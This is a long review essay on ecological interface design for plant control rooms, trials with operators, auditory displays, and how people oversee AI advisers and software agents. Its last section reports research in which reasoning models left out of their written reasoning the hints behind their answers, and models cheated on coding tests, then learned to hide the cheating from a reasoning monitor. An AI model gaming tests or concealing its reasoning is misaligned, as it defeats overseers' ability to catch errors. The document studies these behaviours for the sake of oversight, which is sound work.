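and it will read zero however large the leak becomes. The display looks just as convincing as one with three real sensors. The same can happen when a single model, including an AI model, supplies every value on the screen, because the values may agree with each other and not with the plant. A designer can reduce this risk by marking which values come from sensors and which from calculation.

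### Objections and replies

Mulder and colleagues at Delft University of Technology spent several years using EID to design a display that helps pilots keep a safe distance from other aircraft. They call EID difficult, sometimes tedious and easy to get wrong, because the designer has to understand the work domain extremely well. They defend the effort because designers of automation cannot anticipate everything that will happen in an open system such as air traffic, so somebody has to be able to improvise. This argument is strong for aircraft and nuclear plants, but weaker where surprises are rare or do little harm. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves suggest that a method based on the operator's tasks will probably suit highly procedural work better.

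EID may also take too many resources for an ordinary factory because the factory's data are scattered. Müller and colleagues describe a chocolate-bar wrapping machine that often stops because of a problem at an earlier stage of production, such as the molding unit's settings. The machine's operators usually don't receive data from earlier stages. Müller and colleagues conclude that ideas such as EID can't solve this problem in real plants without more support from technology. They hope newer systems for linking data will provide it.

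Another complaint is that ecological displays are crowded and hard to read. The DURESS display adds flows, balances and their connections to everything on the ordinary plant diagram, even though the plant has only two tanks. Mulder and colleagues reply that it is a misconception to expect ecological displays to be simple. Experts make them for other experts, and the displays are complex because the work is. Vicente and Rasmussen support this view by citing Ashby's principle that a complex system needs a complex controller. Hiding the complexity from the screen doesn't remove it, because the designer, the machine or the operator still has to deal with it.

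That reply justifies only the complexity that comes from the plant. A screen may also be confusing because it is badly designed, and a designer who blames every difficulty on the work will miss this. The reply also depends on operators having thorough training and daily practice, and Vicente and Rasmussen intended the method for such operators. Someone who supervises an unfamiliar system once a month may benefit much less.

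The most serious objection to EID is that it depends on a correct analysis of the work domain. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that designers can't build an abstraction hierarchy from constraints they don't know. Two experiments they cite to support EID make this more worrying. In one, people who received a diagram of possible faults with some branches missing tended to overlook the missing causes, and so did technical experts. In the other, people with a deliberately incomplete diagram of a management decision did worse than people with no diagram. An ecological display that omits an important relation could mislead operators in the same way, and its careful design might make them trust it more.

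Vicente and Rasmussen wrote in 1990 that designers should judge a display's content by analysis and use experiments to decide its form. This is reasonable for DURESS, because the simulation's equations are known exactly, but a real plant may differ from its drawings. If an old bypass pipe, missing from every diagram, carried 1 kilogram a second out of the tank, the display would show missing water from its first day, and operators might learn to ignore it. When a real leak of half a kilogram a second began, they would see only a slightly longer bar.

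But the permanent gap would also give engineers a chance to discover the bypass, which would be much less obvious on a mimic display. They could test the display before relying on it by draining a known amount of water from the real tank and checking that the display shows the same amount missing. This would test the display's content against the plant instead of against the equations used to design it, though it would not prove that the analysis is complete.

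In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), who support EID, acknowledge that attempts to use it, including their own, have led to several usability concerns and misconceptions. They expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on helping people think productively about the problem they face.

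## Trials of ecological interfaces: what operators did better and what they did not

According to the theory behind ecological interface design, a display that shows a plant's constraints should help operators most when something unforeseen goes wrong, and less with familiar faults, which they can handle with procedures and practiced rules. Researchers have been testing this prediction since around the time of Vicente's (1991) doctoral thesis on the method, *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, first with small simulated plants and later with licensed operators in full-scale simulators.

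### Small simulated plants

In a typical laboratory trial, one group runs a simulated plant with a mimic display and another runs it with an ecological display. Both must bring the plant to set targets, such as a certain flow and temperature, and sometimes deal with faults. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, report that many laboratory studies have found benefits, mainly in problem solving, and cite a 2002 review by Vicente. In two experiments that balanced the groups for cognitive style (how people tend to approach a problem), participants with the ecological display reached their targets faster and kept the plant steadier.

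Researchers used a simulated factory to try to separate the effects of two features of ecological interfaces, graphics that show the constraints and the ability to act directly on the screen. They built four interfaces, covering every combination of the two. The interface with both features produced 32 statistically significant advantages, against 28 for the other three combined. These counts don't show how large the advantages were, but they suggest that the graphics are only part of what makes such a display work.

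These results are limited as evidence about oversight. Reaching a target quickly is a control task, whereas the supervisor of an automated plant mostly has to notice when something is wrong. A simulated plant also has no forgotten parts, such as a bypass pipe, that the display might omit. Some of the power plant studies used students, and Lau and colleagues point out that students may behave differently from professional operators.

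Not every laboratory trial favored the ecological display. In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) built one for a simulated pasteurization plant and found that, on average, people diagnosed faults and controlled the plant no better with it than with a mimic display. Reising was mainly interested in what happens when the sensors that supply the display's data are faulty or missing.

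### Faulty and missing sensors

An ecological display combines several readings into one picture, so a single bad sensor can distort the whole picture, whereas on a mimic display it makes only one number wrong. Researchers therefore asked whether ecological displays would fail badly in real plants, where readings are never exact.

Random sensor error seems to do less harm than one might expect. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased noise in some sensors of DURESS III, a version of the simulated two-tank plant. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. Reising likewise found that sensor failures did not harm steady running with either display.

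Missing sensors are a bigger problem. Showing the higher-level relations seemed to help people diagnose faults when each quantity in Reising's plant had its own sensor. Their diagnoses became less accurate when software had to calculate those quantities from sensors elsewhere in the plant, though they still detected faults and reasoned about them better than people with the mimic display.

A small example shows how someone can detect a fault better and still locate it wrongly. Suppose a tank has no inflow sensor, so the display borrows the flow reading from a pump 50 meters upstream. The pump delivers 8 kilograms a second, 1 kilogram leaks from the pipe on the way, 7 reach the tank and 7 leave it. The level is steady. The display calculates

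missing water = 8 − 7 − 0 = 1 kg/s

and draws the loss at the tank. The operator correctly concludes that water is escaping, then sends somebody to inspect the wrong piece of equipment.

An experiment listed alongside *Extending the Ecological Interface Design process* tested how many instruments an ecological display needs. Diagnosis suffered only when the display used a minimal set of instruments, and was best on average when an ecological display was combined with a full set of instruments. A plant that adopts ecological displays without adding sensors may therefore get little of the benefit.

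Some comparisons between ecological and mimic displays are hard to interpret. If the ecological display uses more sensors, those sensors may account for part of any improvement in operators' performance. *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) examines how the displays compare when both have the same sensors.

### Professional operators in a petrochemical simulator

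*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) compared three interfaces in an industrial simulator, where professional operators monitored, diagnosed and responded to several kinds of events. One group used the plant's existing displays, another used an ecological display based only on an analysis of the work domain, and a third used an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks.

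Operators with either ecological display finished the trials faster and took fewer control actions than those with the existing displays. Taking fewer actions is probably a good sign, since Bainbridge described practiced operators as bringing a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. But only the ecological display that included task information also improved fault diagnosis and overall performance scores.

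In theory, describing the plant instead of the operator's tasks should help operators diagnose faults, yet their diagnosis improved only when the designer described the tasks too. Reising had similarly suggested, based on the pasteurization results, that designers add a formal analysis of what operators do. One possible explanation is that an operator who sees an imbalance still has to know what the plant should look like in that phase of work and which checks come next. Designers can use both kinds of analysis, since they don't conflict.

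### Six crews in a reactor simulator

The trial by Lau and colleagues is the most informative of these about oversight because they separately scored what operators did before the first alarm. Six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor ran a full-scope simulator of the same plant at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

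The trial compared three sets of displays:

- Traditional displays put the plant's old wall panels on computer screens, as mimic diagrams.
- Advanced displays kept those diagrams, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some graphics that combine several readings.
- Ecological displays followed the EID method and showed balances of mass and energy. For the rest of the plant, operators with these displays used the traditional ones.

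All three had the same alarms. Crews trained for six hours on the first day and one hour on the second, then ran six scenarios over two days. The plant's procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. Each scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes. The first alarm then sounded, and the crew had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the faults.

Experts listed in advance what a good operator would do in each scenario, with each item worth up to three points. One of them scored the operators live on what they did and said. Earlier research had found that different experts give similar scores with this system, but the expert could presumably see which display an operator was using, which may have influenced the scores.

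The analysis tested whether the display made a difference overall and whether its effect depended on the type of fault and the phase. The F value in the table is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the unexplained variation, so a larger F is harder to attribute to chance.

| Effect on task performance | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Display, depending on type of fault | 1.97 | 0.19 |
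| Display, depending on phase | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Display, depending on type of fault and phase together | 6.08 | 0.02 |

Overall, no display was significantly better than the others. But operators did markedly better with the ecological displays when an unforeseen fault was developing and no alarm had sounded yet (last row). This three-way interaction accounted for 12% of the variance in the scores. In the other situations the differences were negligible.

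That one situation matters a great deal to a supervisor, because it is when a controller may be compensating silently and when there is most time to act. But Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help with unforeseen faults in general, including after the alarm. The second row of the table shows the most direct test of that prediction, and the result is not significant. The pattern they found is narrower than the one they predicted, so a second trial needs to test it as a prediction made in advance.

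They offer two reasons why the advantage disappeared after the alarm. By then, operators were partly carrying out actions they had already chosen, which requires less problem solving. The ecological displays also used the same controls as the traditional ones, because the designers had not developed a new way to control the plant. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was tested.

### How far to trust the reactor result

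Lau and colleagues adjusted the scores in this analysis for workload, which operators rated on a scale from very difficult to very easy. Suppose operators tend to score 0.3 points higher for each step toward "easy". If one operator scores 2.0 in a period rated 3 and another scores 2.3 in a period rated 4, both scores become 2.15 when adjusted to a rating of 3.5.

Adjusting performance scores for workload makes sense if the second operator had an easier scenario, but if the period felt easier because the display was clearer, the adjustment removes a real benefit. That could have happened here, because both the advanced and the ecological displays seemed to reduce workload compared with the traditional ones. The correlation between workload and performance was only 0.31, so the adjustment may not have changed much. But the result would be more convincing if the unadjusted scores showed the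 same pattern.

The sample is also very small. Each crew met each combination of display and fault type once, so the key finding about ecological displays rests on six detection phases of a few minutes each. If six crews tried two equally good displays, all six would do better with the same display about one time in 32. At least five would do so more than one time in five, so a five-to-one split would not be surprising. The published test also uses the size of the differences, so it can get more information from six crews than this count does, but it can't show how other crews would perform.

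Two companion reports looked at situation awareness, or how well operators understood what the plant was doing. *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design* (2007) found that operators had better awareness with ecological displays than with traditional ones in scenarios the plant's procedures did not cover, but found no advantage when operators had procedures to follow. Kwok's *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2007) used three measures of awareness and concluded that operators' awareness was comparable across the two kinds of display. Kwok considered this encouraging because the operators had not used ecological displays before, and expected them to improve with training.

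The two conclusions are compatible if the benefit occurs only in unforeseen events, because averaging over all the scenarios would then dilute it. But these reports come from the same research program and its six crews, so they don't independently confirm the performance result. An unusual crew could affect all of them.

*Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* summarizes research by Anokhin and colleagues, who found that an ecological interface for a nuclear plant reduced errors, reaction time and the load on operators.

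### Slow adoption

Lau and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the nuclear industry had yet to adopt ecological interface design widely. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008), a journal article on the same trial, blamed this partly on the lack of tests in realistic settings. *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* (Lau and Jamieson) also described evidence from industrial settings as "in short supply".

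More evidence might not be enough, because plants rarely replace their control rooms. In *Improving Control Room State Awareness through Complex Sonification Interfaces*, Caldwell and Viraldo (2014) noted that almost all US nuclear plants still had control rooms based on designs from the 1960s and 1970s. The installed hardware is expensive to change and regulators must oversee the work, so years or decades pass between upgrades.

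A plant that adopts ecological displays will probably mix them with older ones, as the reactor trial did. An operator who has learned to look for a leaning line on one screen then has to go back to subtracting numbers on the next. Lau and colleagues consider the mix a weakness of their experiment but typical of industry practice, and they note that nobody had published research on how well the two kinds of display work together.

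### Pilots, drivers and anesthetists

Designers have also applied EID to vehicles. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* reviews this research, which covers drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers.

*Ecological design of augmentation improves helicopter ship landing maneuvers* reports a trial of a visual aid meant to build on the cues that pilots use to regulate a landing. The aid improved landings, but the participants were novices who flew a simplified helicopter in a virtual reality simulator, so the result may not carry over to trained pilots. Interviews and task analysis can miss the cues pilots use because pilots may not be aware of them. The designers therefore also recommend virtual reality experiments, where researchers can track what pilots respond to. Such experiments offer a partial answer to Polanyi's problem, because a designer can look for a cue in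 people's behavior when they can't describe it.

*Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* (2024) summarizes several experiments with drivers. In one, Lee and colleagues found that an ecological display made drivers' judgments more accurate and confident, and helped them understand a situation faster when they could look only briefly. Kim and colleagues tested a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. A virtual shadow cast by a pedestrian worked better than a box drawn around the pedestrian for visibility, attention and awareness of the situation.

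An ecological display can also make people perform worse. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment by Jungk and colleagues on monitoring patients under anesthesia. Every participant who used the standard monitor alone recognized that a simulated patient was losing blood, but three of those who also had the ecological display missed it.

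Eye tracking showed that these participants relied on the new display for almost half the time, and eight of them never used the standard monitor when the new one was available. They took little interest in some elements, such as temperature and fluid management. Jungk and colleagues then interviewed anesthetists, removed those elements and gave more prominence to what participants had looked at most.

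The failure fits the worry that people can trust a careful design before they have good reason to. The redesign also carries a risk. In these scenarios, people looked at temperature and fluids too rarely to justify the space, but EID is supposed to keep relations on the screen in case an unexpected one matters. A designer who removes whatever operators seldom look at will gradually return to a display for familiar events.

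### Showing what the automation is doing

Automation transparency means displaying what an automatic system is doing and why. Adding a controller's effort, limit and goal to an ecological display is one form of it.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what they imply for office automation. In one paper, operators at a nuclear plant supervised the automation better when the display showed clearly which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. Other papers suggest that showing relevant information about the automation reduces mental workload, and that telling people how uncertain a system is affects their attention and situation awareness.

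The nuclear result is encouraging, but it concerns only one display, and not every way of exposing a controller's actions helps. For instance, people did not do significantly better when they could feel a controller's commands through a moving handle than when they had no access to those commands.

Good communication from a system can also make supervisors watch it less. Vu and colleagues describe this as a benefit, because people who know that a system will report critical situations properly can do other work. That is reasonable if the system detects every critical situation, but dangerous if a sensor is drifting, because a transparent controller would then accurately display its effort, goal and reasons, all based on the same wrong reading.

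### Displays for the ear

Many of the lost cues were sounds, so sound seems a natural replacement. Sonification, the use of non-speech sound to convey data, lets people monitor something while looking elsewhere, and the sound changes continuously, as a machine's own noise does.

The pulse oximeter, long used in hospitals, is a successful example. It measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and beeps with each heartbeat, at a pitch that falls as the oxygen falls. *Pulse Oximetry* (2026), a review of its use around surgery, reports that anesthetists in simulations detected low oxygen faster and intervened earlier with a variable pitch than with a fixed one.

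The pitch of a pulse oximeter's tone alone doesn't make it obvious when the oxygen level has left the safe range. In *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display*, Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) added a tremor and a brighter tone to mark the low and critical ranges. Twenty experienced anesthetists each supervised a junior colleague, played by an actor, through two simulated operations while paperwork and interruptions distracted them.

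| | Enhanced sound | Standard sound and alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed oxygen leaving or re-entering the target range | 100% | 73.2% |
| Time to notice | 3.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Identified the new range correctly | 100% | 57.1% |

This is strong evidence because the participants were experienced supervisors and the differences are large. But it probably overstates the gain in a real operating room, where the oxygen level also appears as a number. The researchers left that number off the screen, so participants who were unsure of the standard sound could not check the number.

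The same approach can carry more complicated data. Tiesmeier, Tielking and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction*, tested it on a type of heart attack that raises part of the heart's electrical trace, called the ST segment. An electrocardiogram records the trace from 12 angles. Software sorts each of the 12 values into five levels, from strongly lowered to strongly raised, and plays them as two groups of six short notes. The notes take their pitch from the oximeter's beep:

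f = f₀ · 2^(k/12)

where f₀ is the pitch of the beep and k is the number of semitones above or below it. In the trial f₀ was 554 hertz. A normal segment has k = 0 and sounds at the same pitch as the beep, while a strongly raised one has k = 7 and sounds at about 830 hertz. Abnormal notes are also louder, longer and brighter. The whole pattern repeats every eight heartbeats, or six seconds at the simulated patient's pulse.

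In an earlier listening test, which accompanied *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG* (2025), 44 medical students always distinguished normal traces from abnormal ones. They were right 82% of the time when they also had to identify the location and severity.

For the 2026 trial, the researchers randomly assigned 32 of these students, in pairs, to treat a simulated patient with or without the sound. Every pair could see the trace on a monitor. The trace was normal for the first 90 seconds, then changed. One pair in the sound group dropped out because of a technical fault, leaving seven pairs with sound and eight without.

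| Median time | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| From first recording to second recording | 118 seconds | 262 seconds |
| From second recording to diagnosis | 10 seconds | 36 seconds |
| From first recording to diagnosis | 133 seconds | 302 seconds |

Students with sound saved most of their time before the second recording, which they made about half a minute after the trace changed, while those without it took nearly three minutes. So the sound seems to have helped mainly by prompting students to look again, and less by making the trace easier to interpret. A change in the drone of a suction box did something similar for the paper-makers at Frogmore.

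The trial is small, and by chance the pairs with sound tended to train later in the study. After adjustment for the date, the time saved was 163 seconds (95% confidence interval 74 to 252). All the participants had just practiced with these sounds, and a heart attack was the only emergency. The trial can't show how the sound would perform over a long shift in which nearly every patient is fine.

Sound can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, 40 students with no medical training monitored a simulated patient on a screen behind them while doing arithmetic on a laptop in front. When they heard the patient's breathing as tones, they did the arithmetic faster and answered questions about the patient sooner, but their answers tended to be less accurate. Practicing anesthetists who heard breathing sounds, however, stayed well informed about the patient and performed their other tasks more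 effectively than when they had to watch a screen. Sound can still help beginners with some tasks. *EEG Sonification improves sleep staging performance in novice stagers* (2025) reports that novices classified stages of sleep better when they could hear a patient's brain waves as well as see them.

Most of these sounds convey measurements and their limits, not relations between measurements such as a mass balance. They are evidence that designed sounds can hold a supervisor's attention, but only indirect evidence for ecological displays in the stricter sense.

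### Sound in the control room

Research on control rooms is less advanced. Caldwell and Viraldo's proposal, which includes no trial, would give operators a "sense of the plant" by representing three to six of its most important variables with families of orchestral instruments. As a variable moved away from its target, its sound would gradually get louder, starting well before the variable reached an alarm limit. In 2014 they had begun interviewing operators about which variables to use, and they reported that no standard engineering principles existed for this kind of display.

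Caldwell and Viraldo distinguish two techniques that differ greatly in what they can restore. In parameter mapping, a measured variable controls an artificial sound. For example, a flute playing at 2,000 hertz might represent a turbine turning at 2,000 revolutions a minute. Audification turns a physical signal directly into sound, as a Geiger counter does with radiation.

The flute follows only the turbine's speed, so it would not reveal a rough bearing. Audification of a vibration sensor could reveal one, but it would also bring back all the irrelevant noise, and the operator would need to learn what a healthy turbine sounds like. Parameter mapping suits variables that designers already know are important, while audification suits faults that nobody has described. Replacing the noise of a machine room will probably take some of each.

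### No comparison with the original cue

None of these trials compared an ecological display with the informal cue it might replace. The experiments on moving thrust levers and linked sidesticks tested whether a physical cue helps, while the trials of ecological displays mostly compared them with other screens. In the reactor simulator, neither the operators with mimic diagrams nor those with ecological displays could hear a pump, so the difference between the two groups does not show how either would compare with someone standing next to the pump.

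The evidence therefore supports ecological displays as an improvement on conventional screens, especially for noticing unforeseen faults early. It doesn't yet support the claim that they restore what people lost when they moved into the control room. They may provide less than that, or more, since they can show quantities such as mass balance that people could never hear.

A direct comparison would need separate results for different kinds of fault. Suppose researchers ran a trial with equal numbers of leaks and rough bearings, and the operators detected these invented shares of them:

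| Fault | Mimic display alone | Mimic display, standing by the equipment | Ecological display alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Rough bearings | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 25% | 65% | 45% |

Operators' performance falls by an average of 40 percentage points when they move away from the equipment, and the ecological display restores 20 of those points. The display restores nothing for bearings, because no sensor picks up their sound, but it more than makes up the loss for leaks. Plant managers worried about bearing failures would make a bad decision if they relied on the average.

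The trial would also need real machines with real wear, which a simulator lacks. It would have to give operators enough time with the display for a fair test. Finnish field operators may spend three or four years learning how their equipment should sound and smell, while the crews in the reactor trial had seven hours to learn their display.

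## Evidence from AI systems: what overseers of learned controllers and software agents can see

The trials of ecological displays mostly involved conventional automation. AI systems now advise staff in some of the same kinds of control room, but the results published so far are mainly about efficiency and provide little evidence on whether people notice when the AI is wrong.

### AI advice in control rooms

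On September 21, 2026, the FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART around Washington, and on November 10 it announced that all 22 US en route centers would get it. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART predicts congestion from about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. Specialists in Washington analyze the output and send recommendations to a command center in Virginia, which passes them to facilities. Local managers decide whether to follow the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

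People have much more time here than a crew whose autopilot is running out of range. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff can consider changes hours or days ahead, and the FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a forecast that airlines and air traffic staff share before flights depart. But the manager who makes the decision is two steps away from the analysis. If an outdated staffing figure leads to an unnecessary reroute, the recommendation may still look sensible. Controllers also have evidence that doesn't pass through SMART, such as radar traffic and pilots' voices, but only once the aircraft are flying.

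The FAA counted 180 flights that had taken new routes with SMART's help by early November. On average, they arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. Those figures don't show how many recommendations people rejected, or how many they should have rejected. In October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the agency to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, including a planned 90-day evaluation period. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide 50 days after the launch, and the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that the controllers' union says nobody consulted it on the design, testing or implementation. If so, the designers missed an obvious way to learn which informal cues controllers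 use.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision tools to reach a power grid operator's control room. An overloaded line can set off failures that end in a blackout. GridOptions proposes several plans for preventing overloads within the next 24 hours and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. Operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves.

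If every plan in a set leaves the lines close to their limits, an operator can see that the grid has little room for error that day, which a single recommendation would hide. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier et al., 2020) explains that operators at the French grid company RTE, who had no such tool, mostly looked for solutions by hand and tried them in a simulator. That was slow, but an operator whose first three ideas had failed presumably knew that the situation was unusual. GridOptions can replace part of that experience by showing the trade-offs. But its plans all rely on the same forecasts and grid model, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

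Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability. They suggest letting operators enter their own plans for comparison, and alerting them when the tool recommends an action it has not recommended before. They also describe an earlier proposal in which the AI would raise an alarm in advance whenever it had low confidence in its next actions. Such an alarm would be a fair substitute for a colleague's "I'm not sure about this one", as long as the AI's confidence falls when it is about to be wrong. They report no measurements of how well operators detect faults with GridOptions.

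Both groups also want to replace dozens of separate screens with one interface that ranks the operator's tasks by urgency, which they call hypervision. Operators would do much less searching, but software would decide what deserves their attention, and they might never see an unusual reading that it ranked low. The nuclear operators in the Canadian fieldwork decided for themselves much of what deserved attention.

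Other proposals would use AI to help with diagnosis. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN, who have to combine logbooks, run records and manuals under time pressure. It would suggest diagnostic steps in conversation and link them to the underlying documents so that operators could check the source. *AutoGraph* (2025) connects a fault classifier for nuclear plants to software that retrieves and carries out the matching procedure. A standard classifier always picks one of the faults it was trained on, so it may label an unforeseen fault as a familiar one. The operator would then see a plausible but wrong diagnosis, along with a well-organized procedure based on it.

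In all these cases, a person decides whether to act on the advice. A learned controller that runs a plant directly could be harder to watch. A conventional controller usually corrects a fault through one known valve or pump, so operators know where to look for signs that it is working harder. A controller trained to run a whole pumping station might spread the correction across several pumps. If one pump loses a tenth of its output, the controller might raise five pumps by about 2% each, and no single reading would look odd. A display of the pumps' total effort could reveal the change, but designers would have to work out what total is normal for the day's demand.

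### What a manager learns from watching a person work

The supervisor of a software agent has no physical cues to lose, but may miss the cues people give off when doing office work.

| What a manager notices in a person | What it may mean | Nearest equivalent from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A question or a long pause | The instructions are unclear | A request for clarification, if the agent is set up to make one |
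| Several abandoned attempts | The task is harder than it looked | Failed commands in the action log |
| A visit to a colleague's desk | The worker lacks some knowledge | Searches made and files opened |
| A draft with rough patches | Those parts are unfinished or doubtful | Usually nothing, because the whole text is polished |

Human cues can mislead. Some people sound sure of everything, and a nervous beginner may hesitate over correct work. Managers also see only a small part of what their staff do, while an agent's log can record every command. So agents often leave more evidence than people do, but reading it takes effort.

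Some programmers who check generated code say they lack knowledge they would have gained by writing it. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of people using early AI coding assistants and compares the results with older research on automation. In one experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than those with ordinary autocomplete, and they were no faster when they did finish. Some said they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be. One programmer in another study thought they would have understood the code better if they had written it. People who write code themselves remember which part gave them trouble and look there first for bugs.

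Simkute and colleagues also cite evidence that AI tools introduce subtle bugs that a human programmer would not produce, so a reviewer's experience of human mistakes is little help in finding them. Another study in the review found that programmers coped with large numbers of suggestions by scanning for expected keywords and structures. This is quick, but it can miss errors in code that contains the expected keywords.

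Current models make far fewer errors than the tools in those studies, so the failure rates are out of date, but reviewers may still face the same difficulty. A reviewer who reads 20 changes a day sees four faulty ones a day if one change in five is wrong, but only one every ten days if one in 200 is wrong. Fewer errors get through overall, but the reviewer gets much less practice at recognizing them and, as Bainbridge would have predicted, has more reason to stop looking.

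### Why polished text hides doubt

Polishing a text takes effort, and people find it hard to write clearly about something they haven't worked out, so rough passages tend to coincide with weak thinking. A language model produces smooth sentences just as easily when the content is wrong, so this connection largely disappears in its writing.

Suppose an employee writes 200 short sections, and 20 of them contain a serious error. The writing is visibly rough in 12 of the 20 faulty sections and in 27 of the 180 sound ones. A manager who checks only the 39 rough sections will find 12 of the 20 errors. If an AI system polishes the whole document, or writes it with the same number of errors, the manager has no reason to check one section before another. Checking 39 sections at random will find about 4 of the errors, a third as many.

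Experiments suggest that readers misjudge fluent answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Changing the wording to reflect the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

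Designers can put hesitation back into a model's text, but this helps readers only if the model expresses doubt more often where it is wrong. A model that hedges every sentence gives readers no more information about where it is likely to be wrong than one that never hedges.

People may also misjudge their own performance when they use AI. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) cites an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores on reasoning tasks but also led them to overestimate how well they had done. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. While exploring the literature for the paper, Simões-Marques also found that several language models gave convincing references with invented authors and titles, or attributed real ideas to the wrong papers.

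### Reading an agent's plan, log and reasoning

An agent's supervisor can inspect more than the finished text. Many agents write a plan before they start and write out their reasoning as they work, and the software around them logs each action.

An agent's plan is short enough to read, but a wrong plan can look fine. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks, with varying degrees of involvement in its planning and execution. People could work well with the agent when the plan was good and they took part in carrying it out, but they too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible.

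Written reasoning is more revealing because each piece a model writes can influence what it writes next, but it can still leave out what mattered. The model also processes its whole input internally, and nothing forces it to write down every influence on its answer. Training usually rewards the result, not the completeness of the explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a supervisor would have read an argument for the answer that omitted the hint behind it.

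Those models are old and the hints were artificial, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. Incomplete reasoning can still be good evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one language model to catch another cheating on coding tasks, for example by making tests pass without doing the work. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. But when the researchers trained the model hard against suspicious reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. The reasoning was a useful cue as long as training hadn't removed the signs of cheating, much as a tacit signal is informative partly because nobody designed it to reassure anyone.

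The monitor in that experiment was software, but people get tired. Simões-Marques notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions before it presents a result. At 20 seconds each, a person would need 100 minutes to read 300 decisions. Logs also show what an agent did more readily than what it failed to do, since a backup it never made leaves no entry.

### Twelve graders oversee an AI

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops to observe how people check an AI's work. The 12 participants had grading experience in computer science or psychology. A language model had graded 82 answers to test questions. The participants received the answers, the model's points and a sample solution on paper, and had 20 minutes to check the grading, or about 15 seconds per answer.

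Most participants started by regrading everything themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and concluded that they could not finish. One participant blamed the layout, saying it looked so much like a normal pile of exams that "I reverted to old habits". Afterwards they discussed other approaches, such as checking only answers with zero or full points, unusual answers, or cases where a point might decide whether a student passed. Some suggested picking the easiest or most fun answers to check.

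Faas and colleagues drew four requirements from the discussions. Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to understand what the AI was good at and how it had reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people and with the AI.

In a second session, the groups made paper mock-ups of a better interface. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it invites people to go through every answer. Others sorted the answers by type or by the AI's confidence, so a person could start "where they need me most". One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other graders, and another drew an AI penguin that danced when a student did well.

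Some of these wishes conflict with effective oversight. Odd answers are fun to share, but the grading errors may be in other answers. Simões-Marques warns that a warm, articulate system can win trust that has little to do with its accuracy, and a dancing penguin might have that effect. Sorting by confidence will bury the AI's confident mistakes. Regrading everything was a bad use of time, but it gave the participants their own judgments to compare with the AI's.

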